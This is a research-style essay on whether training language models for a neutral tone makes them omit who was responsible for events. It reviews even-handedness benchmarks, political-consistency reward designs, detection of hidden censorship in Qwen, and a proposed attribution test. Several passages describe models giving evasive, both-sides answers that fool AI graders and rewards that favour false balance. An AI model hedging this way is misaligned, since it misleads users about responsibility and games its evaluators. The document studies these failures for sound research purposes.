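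The stories tended to keep an active verb but change its subject, as when a conversation "escalated" into an assault. Counting passive sentences would not have revealed the problem, because passives without an agent made up 5.9% of the verbs in the stories, compared with 11.6% in the original articles.

In this study, neutral tone seems directly tied to softened blame. Park and colleagues assigned each story one of 12 narrators and told the model to use that narrator's voice and emotional tone. Among cases where a judge found an unjustified distortion of the perpetrator's role, the role was softened in 83% of those narrated by the "neutral observer", the highest rate for any narrator, and in 38% of those narrated by bereaved relatives.

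Those percentages are based on very different numbers of distortions. Judges recorded 42 in the neutral observer's stories, 124 in the victim's and 239 in the perpetrator's, although each narrator told roughly the same number of stories. Stories in a neutral voice had fewer distortions than those in most other voices, but the distortions they had mostly favoured the perpetrator. Each article had only one narrator, so some of the difference may come from the articles.

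HistoricalMisinfo found a similar effect of format. Models failed most often when writing social media posts, museum labels, debates and commemorative speeches, and least often when writing fact checks, data records and textbook chapters. Lack of space is only part of the reason, since the posts could run to 280 characters and "The owner locked two exits, and twelve people died" takes about 50. The data record had fields for key figures and casualties, which may have prompted models to supply facts they would otherwise have left out.

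### Sources, training data and censorship

A chatbot that searches the web may also fail to say who is responsible for an event because it found a poor source. In the NPR test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. Forum AI found that 35% of answers on foreign policy cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state. NewsGuard found that Microsoft's Copilot, when asked about a petition in Taiwan, cited a site that French investigators had linked to employees of Chinese state media.

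Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about that day's BBC news. The best scored over 90% on multiple-choice questions. More than 70% of all errors came from failing to find the right information rather than from faulty reasoning. When a model omits the name of whoever an inquiry blamed, giving it the inquiry's report would help show why. The model should then include the name if the cause was a poor search, but still omit it if the cause was a learned preference for vague answers.

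The bias may enter earlier, in the text a model first learns from. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies of this possibility. Several form a case study of China, which began by examining state media in open collections of training text and included experiments in training models on such material. Another compared answers in the languages of many countries. In an article for Good Authority, the researchers report that the less free a country's media are, the more the answers in its language favour those in power. They add that no single study could prove that training data is the cause. They measured how favourable the answers were, not whether the answers named anyone. But state newspapers seldom name the state as the culprit, and a model could pick up that omission before any rater saw its answers.

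A developer can also train a model to avoid a subject, perhaps because the law requires it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looked for signs of this in Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers adjusted a base model until its internal activity matched that of the chat version on harmless text. The match held for other subjects but failed on prompts that are politically sensitive in China. The same procedure on a pair of Meta's Llama 2 models produced no such mismatch.

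The gap suggests that Qwen's sensitivity arose after the first stage of training, in the period that includes preference training. The researchers don't call it deliberate, because comparing the two versions can't distinguish an intended change from a side effect. The same problem would affect any before-and-after test of neutral tone. If a chat model names the army responsible for a massacre less often than its base model does, the cause could be raters who liked calm answers or a developer who removed the subject on purpose.

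The pattern of omissions could help distinguish censorship from a general preference for vague answers. Censorship should mainly affect subjects that a developer's own government wants to avoid, whereas a preference for vagueness should also affect answers about German and Guinean events. HistoricalMisinfo could support this comparison because it includes 100 events from China and tests five models, two of them from Chinese companies. But Ortu and colleagues pool all five models in their figures for each country, including the 17.8% failure rate for China. They don't report whether Qwen and DeepSeek did worse on Chinese events than GPT-4.1-mini did. The dataset is public, so other researchers could check.

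## Tests that score balance and substance

The audits compared answers with an account that researchers had written or checked beforehand, but another kind of test needs no such account. Researchers give a model two matching requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a Republican health policy and an essay for its Democratic rival, then check whether the model handled both equally well. Anthropic runs thousands of such prompts on its models, and another group has turned the idea into a training method. However, a model might pass by being equally vague with both sides instead of equally clear.

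### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic published an automated version of its test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks include writing arguments and persuasive essays, evaluating evidence, giving opinions and telling funny stories. An AI grader, originally Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores the answers on three measures.

Even-handedness is the main measure. The grader checks whether the model gives both sides similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. The other two are how often answers acknowledge opposing perspectives and how often the model refuses.

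In November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Newer Claude models have mostly done better. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives April scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, gives the model 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

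By October the figure was 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The machine-run news site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result on the Anthropic pages it checked. It also tested Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on 36 pairs of its own, and two judges from other companies passed between 34 and 36 of them, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish a model that scores 99% from one that scores 90%.

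Scores this high leave little room for improvement on the test, but the test covers only part of what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations, in which about 5.75% of those in the United States touched on politics, policy or social issues. People were following the news, researching policy and learning about candidates, and only about 0.01% of conversations included a request for advice on how to vote. A question about who caused a disaster is closer to these everyday uses than to a request for a persuasive essay or a funny story.

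### Credit for "however"

The grader scores opposing perspectives by checking whether an argument contains qualifications such as "however" and "although", and whether the answer presents the other side's views. In November 2025, Opus 4.1 did this in 46% of answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Anthropic labels its chart of this measure "Higher is better".

On most of the test's topics that is reasonable. An essay in favour of school vouchers is more honest if it admits there is a case against them. But the measure counts qualifications without checking whether the evidence justifies them. "The owner locked two exits, and twelve people died" would get no credit. Adding "However, the owner disputes this" would get credit even if the owner had no evidence. A high score therefore can't distinguish a model that reports real disagreement from one that adds a disclaimer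 out of habit, as the chat version of Llama does in Tam's steak example.

### A vague answer that passed

Anthropic also checked whether the choice of grader mattered. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. In an appendix, Anthropic describes using GPT-5 to grade a sample of 250 prompts. The graders differed most on Llama 4, so staff read the answers themselves.

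They found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. Such an answer might say only that the issue is complex and that people disagree. Claude failed these pairs. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was much more persuasive.

Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened, though the overall agreement of 92% suggests that it was uncommon. It is still a documented case of an AI judge accepting a neutral tone in place of an answer. Anthropic was using the grader to measure models. If a developer used a similar grader to supply a training reward, the training would reward vague answers, and the model would have many attempts to find the ones that the grader wrongly accepts.

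Some researchers regard this kind of answer as legitimate. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that developers can only approximate neutrality, and list "avoidance" as one of eight ways to do so. If asked what share of a budget should go to schools, an avoidant model might reply that schools serve students between the ages of 5 and 18. Fisher and colleagues rate avoidance as safe and fair, but unclear and bad for users' control over what they learn. Avoidance is a defensible way to decline a question about spending priorities, but a model that is asked who locked the exits is being evasive if it replies with some other true statement about the exits.

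### Two scores for political consistency

Phan and colleagues designed their test and training method, Political Consistency Training, to stop a model from passing in this way. They target covert political bias, in which a model takes no open position but treats the two sides differently. They give the example of a speech that "was received well" although it included controversial claims. Mentioning the controversial claims last leaves a worse impression of the speech than mentioning the good reception last, even though the facts are the same.

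The test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. A model must explain how each subject is good, bad, right and wrong, and each of these requests comes in five forms. This produces 1,000 pairs of answers.

One AI judge reads both answers in a pair and looks for differences in framing and rhetoric. It rates the pair as having no bias, slight bias or frequent bias, and the average rating is the sentiment consistency score. Another judge reads each answer separately and rates it unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful, which gives the helpfulness consistency score. Higher scores are better on both measures.

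A model that answers everything with caveats, both-sides framing and no conclusion does well on sentiment consistency, because it is equally noncommittal about Obama and Reagan, but badly on helpfulness consistency, because it never does what the user asked. A model that adopts whatever slant the user requests is helpful every time, but it may do badly on sentiment consistency, because its answers may be far more slanted for one side than for the other.

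A long passage of counterarguments raises a model's opposing-perspectives score in Anthropic's test but lowers its helpfulness score in Phan and colleagues' test, although their judge accepts one brief caveat.

### Hidden agents as a form of bias

The sentiment judge uses a list of 38 techniques in seven categories. One category, agency and causality, covers how an answer assigns or obscures blame. It includes writing "Mistakes were made" instead of "The CEO made mistakes", and "The destruction occurred" instead of "The army destroyed it". Moreno-Medina and colleagues tested these two techniques, agent omission and nominalisation, on readers. According to the list, obscuring who acted favours the person or group that did. Another technique is to blame an opponent's failures on personal flaws and an ally's on circumstances.

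This is the most explicit treatment of attribution in any published reward for political balance. But the judge counts these techniques only when they make the two answers differ. If a model writes that "the destruction occurred" no matter which side's army was responsible, the two answers are symmetrical and should pass. The test can therefore catch a model that names one side's culprits and hides the other's, but it will tend to miss a model that hides the culprits on both sides.

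In the paper's opening example, GPT-5.5 received matching requests to attack Christianity and Islam. It wrote a long critique of Christianity that blamed the religion and its authorities for a series of harms, but it refused a blanket attack on Islam and attributed harms to particular laws, extremist movements and patriarchal interpretations. Phan and colleagues are right to object to this contrast, though the answer about Islam is more precise about who did what. A model could fix the imbalance by being equally precise about Christianity or by blaming both religions wholesale, and scoring for symmetry would not favor the more accurate fix.

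### A reward that multiplies balance by helpfulness

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on 500 prompts for each kind of consistency. Half of the prompts asked how good or bad some political position, policy or person was, and the reward for these depended only on helpfulness. The other half had the form "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For these the reward was:

reward = r_bias(b) × r_aux(h)

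Here b is a score for political slant from 1 to 5. To set the scale, another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote two answers on each topic, called anchors, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. An answer as slanted as the left anchor scores 1, one as slanted as the right anchor scores 5, and the midpoint is 3. r_bias converts scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1 points. Similarly, h is a helpfulness score of 0, 1 or 2, which r_aux converts into 0, 1 or 3 points.

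Multiplying the two gives the following rewards.

| Slant | No evaluation, or broken | Details but an empty conclusion | Substance and a real conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Midpoint between the anchors** | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| **Somewhat slanted** | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| **As slanted as an anchor** | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Because the reward multiplies the two parts, a perfectly balanced answer with no substance gets zero. If the reward added them, that answer would still get the full 4 points for balance. Multiplication protects less well against answers in the middle column, which set out both sides and then conclude that "the debate continues". At the midpoint, such an answer gets 4, which is more than the 3 for a substantive answer as slanted as one of the anchors but less than the 6 for a substantive answer with a milder slant.

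The separate helpfulness reward comes closer to scoring tone and substance independently, and it penalises heated wording much less than a lack of substance. An answer with specific evidence and a measured tone can earn 2 points if it also shows awareness of strong opposing views. The same evidence in hyperbolic language earns at most 1. A confident, well-organised answer without specific evidence loses half a point, and one that mostly says "both sides have valid points" loses 1 or 2.

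Even so, an answer can meet the judge's definition of evidence without naming a culprit. Dates, statistics, events and quotations all count, so an answer about the factory fire could give the date, the number of exits and the number of deaths without mentioning the owner.

### Results for Qwen and commercial models

Training raised Qwen3-14B's sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The table compares it with some of the commercial models in the paper, which date from spring 2026 or earlier.

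| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B before training** | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| **Qwen3-14B after training** | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 48.6% | 24.4% |

Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, is the clearest case of uniform caution. Of the commercial models in the paper, it has the highest sentiment consistency and the lowest helpfulness consistency, so a developer who looked only at sentiment consistency would have thought it the best of them.

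The gains for Qwen are large, and they don't depend on a single judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the scores during training, and GPT-5.5 supplied those in the table. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge, the gain in sentiment consistency was smaller, from 20.6% to 45.2%. Some of the test's requests closely resemble the training prompts, which probably helped. But Qwen's score also rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's even-handedness test, which uses quite different requests, and its refusals fell from 4% to zero.

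Since each pair can receive only one of three marks, a score of 61.5% means the judge found some bias in at least 38% of pairs.

Opus 4.7's score for balance depends heavily on how balance is defined. The model scored 90% for even-handedness when Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test and 95% when Anthropic ran it, but its sentiment consistency was 39.3%. Anthropic's grader mainly checks whether both sides got comparable help, while the sentiment judge also checks for small differences in wording and emphasis.

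### Rewarding balance alone

A model trained on balance alone would give the most direct evidence on whether rewarding a neutral style causes evasion. Phan and colleagues write that sentiment training alone pushes a model towards uniform caution, with "hedging, refusal, and both-sides framing" in place of helpful answers. They say this is why they combine the two kinds of training.

Neither the main text nor the appendices report scores for a model trained only on sentiment prompts, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is also unclear whether the sentiment reward kept its helpfulness multiplier in such training. If it did, even a reward designed to punish fence-sitting failed to prevent it. If the researchers removed the multiplier, the result is less surprising. Publishing both scores for each version would answer this, and the experiment needs only a small model and about 500 prompts.

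Phan and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 with and without the system prompt that Anthropic uses to keep Claude even-handed. With the prompt, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two scores barely changed. Many answers went from fully helpful to partly helpful.

Part of this apparent trade of substance for balance may come from how the scores are defined. Under Anthropic's prompt, Claude must end any persuasive text with opposing perspectives or disputes about the evidence. The helpfulness judge marks down answers that discuss the other side at length. Claude may therefore have kept all its facts and still lost marks for following the prompt. The experiment also changed a prompt rather than training a model, so it can't show what training with a reward would do.

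Even if a published result showed that training only for balance makes a model hedge on subjects such as Nancy Pelosi and gun control, researchers would still have to check whether the same model had stopped saying who was to blame when the evidence made it clear.

### The midpoint in a question of blame

Suppose the factory fire becomes a partisan issue. The left anchor emphasizes the owner's decision to lock the exits, and the right anchor emphasizes the fire brigade's slow arrival. The inquiry has found that the locked exits caused the deaths and that a faster response would not have saved anyone.

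An answer that reports these findings and concludes that the owner's act caused the deaths is accurate and calm, but it is closer to the left anchor, so a judge might give it a slant score of 2 and a reward of 6. Another answer gives the locked exits and the slow response equal weight, supplies details on each, and concludes that both factory owners and public services must do better. It sits at the midpoint and reaches a conclusion, so it could receive a reward of 12. The multiplier does not penalize the second answer's false balance, because the answer has plenty of substance.

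Parts of the method work against this outcome. The instructions for writing the anchors forbid incorrect claims, so the right anchor could not say that the exits were open. The judge's list of biases also includes false balance, which it describes as favouring the less credible side. A careful judge who knew the inquiry's findings might therefore move the second answer away from the midpoint. But an anchor can leave out the owner without making an incorrect claim, and the judge receives the two anchors but not the inquiry report.

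The reward also works badly when an answer is right to withhold judgment. Under the judge's rules, an answer that describes a topic factually without evaluating it gets a helpfulness score of 0, and therefore no reward. The good answer from the morning after the fire would get no reward because it doesn't say who was to blame, while a slanted guess could earn 3. This matters little for topics people have debated for decades, but it would be a poor rule for breaking news.

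Fisher and colleagues raise a more basic objection to midpoints: moderate views between left and right are themselves a political position. They also warn of false balance. Phan and colleagues partly agree, noting that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus position and that a model trained with lopsided anchors will inherit the error. They audited four models as possible writers of anchors and found that 55.4% of GPT-5.5's pairs were too alike to be very useful, compared with 2.4% of Gemini's. They checked whether the two anchors differed, but not whether the truth lay between them.

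### Symmetry and truth

Comparing two answers with each other can't show whether either is true. If a model invented a scandal for each of two politicians, its answers would be symmetrical. But accurate answers can be asymmetrical when the facts about each politician differ. One of the 50 pairs is Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and one request is for evidence that each is bad. In 2024 a New York jury convicted Trump of falsifying business records, a felony. Sanders has no felony conviction, so an accurate answer about Trump can include a verdict that has no counterpart in the answer about Sanders.

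The judge might correctly attribute the difference to the facts. But its instructions don't include a step for checking this, and they define an unbiased pair as one with no detectable asymmetry. Leaving out the conviction would make the pair more symmetrical. Anthropic's grader has a similar problem because it checks whether the evidence on both sides is similarly strong, including for prompts about what research supports a claim.

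Nobody built these tests to judge factual attributions. Anthropic's test covers contested questions in American politics. Phan and colleagues took their training topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and had a model remove purely scientific or historical entries, as well as regional conflicts with no clear American left and right. These filters would have excluded Flight MH17. They intend the method to act only on contested differences between left-leaning and right-leaning framings and to leave consensus positions unchanged. On abortion or gun control, equal treatment is a sensible goal, and a model that argues well for only one side is a problem.

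This reply mostly works as a defence of the tests, but it is less reassuring about the training. The filter's main criterion is that "people have strong opposing views" on a topic, and it doesn't check whether the evidence supports one of those views. A settled finding could therefore become a training topic if enough people on one side of American politics rejected it.

Training can also affect a model's behaviour on topics that the training did not cover. After Phan and colleagues' training, Qwen had the welcome side effect of valuing the lives of people of different races more equally, although the training prompts did not include such questions. A habit of looking for the midpoint could spread to questions of fact in the same way, and the paper's other tests would not detect it, because they cover even-handedness, policy preferences and the value of lives.

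## A test that varies tone and attribution separately

To detect a habit like that, researchers would have to ask a model about both events with a known culprit and events on which it ought to withhold judgment, and score tone separately from attribution. Nobody appears to have published a test that does all of this. The design below is a proposal, based mostly on methods that researchers have used for other purposes.

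### Choosing the events

An event would count as settled if a court, a public inquiry or several independent investigations had established who did what, and as open otherwise. For each event, the designers would write a short dossier listing the evidence, who published it and when. The dates matter because an event can move from one group to the other. The crash of Flight MH17 was open on the day it happened and settled by the time of the Dutch verdict in 2022.

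The test should use invented events, such as the factory fire, or real events that are still unresolved. MH17 is less suitable, even if the model gets a 2014 dossier in one trial and a 2022 dossier in another so that only the evidence differs. The verdict is probably in the model's training data, so if the model names Russia when given only the 2014 dossier, its answer may come from that data rather than the dossier.

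The designers would ask every question with the dossier and without it, to distinguish evasion from ignorance.

The culprits should also vary, and include politicians from the left and the right as well as Western governments and their rivals. The groups should be similar in the number of deaths, the age of the event and the amount written about it, or a model's lack of information about Guinea will look like a bias in Guinea's favour. The language of the question should vary too. *Same question, different history* (2026) reports that models credit different people with the same invention depending on the language. A class may learn about Alberto Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian aviation pioneer, if it asks in Portuguese but not if it asks in English. The paper tested only low-stakes disputes, but suggests that the same thing could happen with more serious ones.

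The choice of which events count as settled could bias the whole test, so a panel from several countries should make it under a published rule, before seeing any model's answers. For *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, two psychology experts independently judged how much responsibility and blame each person in a story deserved. They gave the same label 86.8% of the time, and the researchers dropped every question on which the experts disagreed. That produces clean labels but removes the hard cases. It would be better to keep events that split the panel as a third group and publish their results separately. The Al-Ahli explosion would probably belong in that group.

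Official findings can also be wrong. In 1944 a Soviet commission reported that German forces had murdered thousands of Polish officers at Katyn. The Soviet secret police had killed them in 1940, as Moscow admitted in 1990. A test that relied on the commission would have penalised models for correctly blaming the Soviet police. The panel should therefore never clear a government on the basis of its own inquiry alone, and should look for a second source that the government does not control. A denial by the accused party, without evidence, would not be enough to reopen a settled event. The designers could also recalculate the results without each type of source in turn, to see whether the ranking of models depends on one of them.

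### Asking the questions

Small changes in a prompt can change a model's answer. In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept a set of stereotype questions fixed and varied the place, year, style and audience in the prompt. In a side experiment, they asked a model to choose whether the witness to a minor crime would turn to the police, family or a neighbour. GPT-3.5 chose the police 13.2 percentage points less often when the prompt read "a car was broken into" than when it read "someone broke into a car".

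The test therefore needs more than one wording per event. "What happened at the factory?" lets the model choose what to include. "Who was responsible for the deaths?" asks for the attribution directly, while "Who is to blame?" lets the model discuss the moral dispute instead of naming who was responsible. The designers should also record whether a request invites a slanted account, as Ortu and colleagues do in their instructions for judges.

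Another version of each question would add an instruction to be both neutral and explicit. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025), an entry in a competition on how news articles portray people, contains a suitable prompt. The prompt is for a summary focused on one person or organisation, and it includes the instruction "Clearly state their involvement, actions, and framing within the event," followed by an instruction to use a factual and neutral tone. If a model leaves out the factory owner when answering an ordinary question but names the owner in a neutral tone under this prompt, then it is able to be both neutral and explicit, and the omission is its default behaviour.

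The competition entry also tested whether GPT-4o could tell if an article presented somebody as a protagonist, an antagonist or an innocent party. It was right 89–93% of the time when it read the full article, but only 69–73% of the time when it read a neutral summary. The correct label depended on how the article's author portrayed the person, and much of that portrayal comes from loaded language. A neutral summary is supposed to remove such language, so it could report everything the person did and still score badly. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that neutral summaries lose track of who did what. A test of attribution should ask what people did rather than how they were portrayed.

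### Scoring tone

The people who score tone should not judge the facts. They would see an answer with the names replaced by placeholders and would mark loaded words and expressions of emotion. They would not be told whether the event is settled.

Their comments would help show what they were reacting to. Stray and colleagues used an AI model to sort participants' complaints about AI answers into categories that include inappropriate tone, false balance and factual inaccuracy. They gave the model only each participant's comment, not the answer, so it could not add faults that the participant had not mentioned.

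Raters or an AI judge may still score a plain accusation as hostile. To check, the designers would include pairs of answers that are equally calm and differ only in whether they name the owner. The two answers should get the same tone score on average. If the one that names the owner scores lower, the raters or the judge are confusing tone with content, and the designers need clearer instructions or a different judge before they use any of the scores.

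### Scoring attribution

A second group of people would see only the model's answer and respond to four questions about what they had learned from it, each with the option "the answer doesn't say". The table gives the correct responses for the factory fire at two dates.

| Question | After the inquiry | The morning after |
|---|---|---|
| **Who acted?** | The owner, who locked two exits | Nobody knows yet |
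| **What did the act cause?** | Twelve deaths, because people could not get out | Nobody knows yet whether anyone's act caused the twelve deaths |
| **Who established this?** | The official inquiry | Nobody yet, though survivors say that two exits would not open |
| **What remains disputed?** | Whether the owner was morally or legally at fault | Why the exits would not open |

Asking the questions separately shows which fault a sentence has. "Critics say the owner locked the exits" satisfies the first question but not the third, because it doesn't identify the critics. Phan and colleagues list such vague sourcing as a form of bias, along with labels that raise or lower a source's standing, such as "the respected analyst" and "the partisan blogger".

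Readers may name the right actor because they already knew or guessed. Many people could say who shot down flight MH17 after reading an answer that never says who did it. Another group should therefore answer the same questions without reading anything, to show what people already knew. Readers should also underline the words that told them who acted, because a test that counted guesses would miss some omissions. For example, Moreno-Medina and colleagues put the phrase "officer-involved shooting" into their agentless stories because readers could not otherwise have inferred that police were present, and a reader can guess from that phrase who fired.

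The readers would then retell the event in their own words, as participants did in that experiment. Half could do this the next day instead of minutes later, to show whether the effect of the wording lasts.

Software can check many more answers. Moreno-Medina and colleagues first used a program that finds all the expressions for the same person, so that "the suspect" and "he" count as one person. A second program identified who acted and who was affected for each verb, such as "kill" or "shoot". The same two steps would work for "locked", with a new list of verbs for each kind of event.

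However, the software processes one sentence at a time, and writers often spread an attribution over several. Every story about a civilian killing in the study's main sample named a suspect, but only about 1% of the sentences that described the death did. Writers usually named the suspect in a separate sentence. The main score should therefore come from readers' answers, and the automatic labels can show which kind of sentence replaced a lost attribution.

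### Three models and three rankings

Suppose three models answer questions about 100 settled and 100 open events. For a settled event, "attributed" means readers could learn from the answer who acted. For an open event, it means the answer named a culprit as fact. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Calm answers | Settled events attributed | Open events attributed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
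| **X** | 95% | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| **Y** | 93% | 92 | 40 | 52 |
| **Z** | 92% | 90 | 6 | 84 |

A developer who measured only tone would rank X first, even though X leaves out the culprit in 40 settled cases. A developer who measured only attribution on settled events would choose Y, which also makes 40 unsupported accusations. Subtracting unsupported accusations from supported ones puts Z far ahead, because Z usually names a culprit when the evidence supports it and seldom does otherwise. A model that always or never named someone would score zero on this measure.

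Two of these three rankings depend on very small gaps. X is two points calmer than Y, and Y attributes two more settled events than Z. With this number of events, chance could easily produce either gap. The margin of error on the difference is about 11 points for X and Y and 7 or 8 for Z, so Z's lead is real but the order of X and Y is uncertain. Comparing the models event by event would reduce the noise, because some events are hard for every model. Basu and Chakraborty do this with their stereotype questions by taking the difference for each item before averaging.

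The difference treats a missed attribution and a false accusation as equally bad, which many people would dispute. If a false accusation is nine times as bad, X's errors add up to 85 (40 + 9 × 5), Y's to 368 and Z's to 64. Z still does best, and X would do better only if a false accusation were more than 30 times as bad as a missed attribution. A published test should give both counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

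The test should also report how often an answer is both calm and correct. Z named the culprit in 90 of the 100 settled cases, and 16 of its 200 answers overall were heated. If all 16 heated answers were among those 90, Z named the culprit calmly in only 74 settled cases.

### False accusations against real people

Model Y's 40 accusations would create a legal problem as well as earn it a low score. If the open events involve living people, the test prompts models to defame them, and publishing the answers would repeat the defamation. The designers can reduce this risk by using invented people for most open events and withholding any answer that makes an unsupported accusation against a real person.

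The test need not reward reckless wording about settled events. "A Dutch court convicted three men of murder" should get full marks because it identifies who was responsible and who established it. Many legal systems give some protection to fair and accurate reports of court proceedings, so the safer wording is often also more informative. The answer key should name an individual only where the finding does. If an inquiry blames a company, the company is the correct answer.

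### Testing a reward model with four answers

The test described so far measures finished models. To find out whether a reward model penalises attribution, researchers could give it the four answers about the fire from the start of this discussion. With scores CN (calm, names the owner), CO (calm, omits the owner), HN (heated, names the owner) and HO (heated, omits the owner), the three effects are:

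tone effect = [(CN − HN) + (CO − HO)] / 2

attribution effect = [(CN − CO) + (HN − HO)] / 2

interaction = (CN − CO) − (HN − HO)

The interaction measures whether naming the owner changes the score by a different amount in calm answers than in heated ones. Suppose the scores are CN = 2.0, CO = 2.3, HN = 1.0 and HO = 0.5. The tone effect is 1.4, so calm answers score much higher. The attribution effect is only 0.1 because it averages two opposite changes. Naming the owner adds 0.5 to a heated answer and takes 0.3 away from a calm one, which makes the interaction −0.8. Training on these scores will produce mostly calm answers, and among those the evasive version scores higher.

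Real answers rarely come in such neat sets, so a language model would have to write most of them. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed the method of rewriting an answer twice, which Bharadwaj and colleagues used for vagueness. *RATE* proves that the method gives a correct estimate on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's accidental changes, such as fixing typos, do not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature under study. The second is that the effect of these changes on the score simply adds to the feature's effect.

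The first assumption is doubtful for attribution. A rewriter can remove the owner by deleting a few words, but adding the owner requires a fact and perhaps a source, which makes the answer longer. People should therefore check the rewrites. One set of evasive answers could also include another true detail of about the same length, such as the time of the fire, so that length alone can't explain a difference in scores.

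Reber and colleagues also warn that removing a feature from answers that have it may change the score by a different amount than adding it to answers that lack it. The effect of removal matters more for evasion, since the worry is that training removes attributions a model would otherwise have made.

The researchers would then put the dossier from the morning after the fire in the prompt and repeat the exercise. A good reward model would now score the calm answer that names the owner below the one that doesn't. If it scores the same answer higher whatever the dossier contains, it has learned to reward or penalize accusations in general. Human raters should judge the same sets, some with the dossier and some without it, and be able to declare a tie, as Bharadwaj and colleagues allowed, because a forced choice makes indifference look like a weak preference.

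### Training copies of one model

A reward model that penalises attribution might still have little effect on a language model's behaviour. To find out, researchers would need to train copies of the same model with different rewards.

The closest precedent is *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The researchers trained five models on 3,667 answers rewritten to sound warmer while keeping their content. The warm models' error rates on factual questions, medical questions and requests involving disinformation were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. Their answers were also shorter, but the increase was still 6.99 points after the researchers allowed for length.

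For two of the models, Ibrahim and colleagues trained another copy on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten in a cold style they describe as direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the condition, the copies' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower. Training a model to sound unemotional did not generally make it less accurate, which is mildly encouraging for neutral tone. But the cold style was also direct, unlike an evasive answer about who was to blame, and none of the four sets of questions measured whether answers named who was responsible for an event.

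A later paper, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), disputes the finding about warmth. Shi and colleagues also trained a copy on the original answers, with no change of tone. That copy often got worse by at least as much as the warm copy. For example, a small Llama model's score on a test of resistance to common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65% after either kind of training. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the damage came from the conversations used for training, which had little in common with the test questions.

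The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained smaller models on about 15,900 conversations, nearly ten times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues used. Small models may lose more from such training. But the criticism shows why comparing a trained model with the untrained original isn't enough.

*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) shows the same thing more cleanly. The researchers trained two copies of a model on 7,377 pairs of answers that were identical except for the marker around the final result. One copy switched to the new marker and the other kept the old one. Three separate runs gave almost the same result. Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 55% in both copies. Anyone who compared only the first copy with the original model would have wrongly blamed the new marker for the loss.

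An experiment on neutral tone would therefore need at least three copies, trained on the same prompts for the same number of steps:

| Copy | Reward during training |
|---|---|
| **Control** | Something unrelated to tone or attribution, such as British spelling |
| **Tone** | Calm wording |
| **Tone and attribution** | Calm wording, plus naming the culprit in settled events and withholding a name in open ones |

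The prompts used in training should cover different events from those in the test. If the tone copy attributes fewer settled events than the control, the reward for calm wording caused the loss. If it also names fewer culprits in open events, it has become less likely to name anyone, which is welcome only in the open events. If the third copy is as calm as the second but attributes as many settled events as the control, developers can get both calm wording and attribution by rewarding both. Shi and colleagues similarly recommend rewarding empathy and correctness together. When they trained one model with an empathy reward, in a single run, its empathy rose but its factual recall and honesty fell.

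An ordinary reward model used to reward tone may penalise attribution itself, so the researchers should train one tone copy with it and another with a judge that has passed the check on equally calm answers. If only the first copy becomes evasive, the reward model is the cause. If both do, the starting model's calm answers may already have named fewer culprits than its heated ones. Comparing only the calm answers before and after training would show whether this is so.

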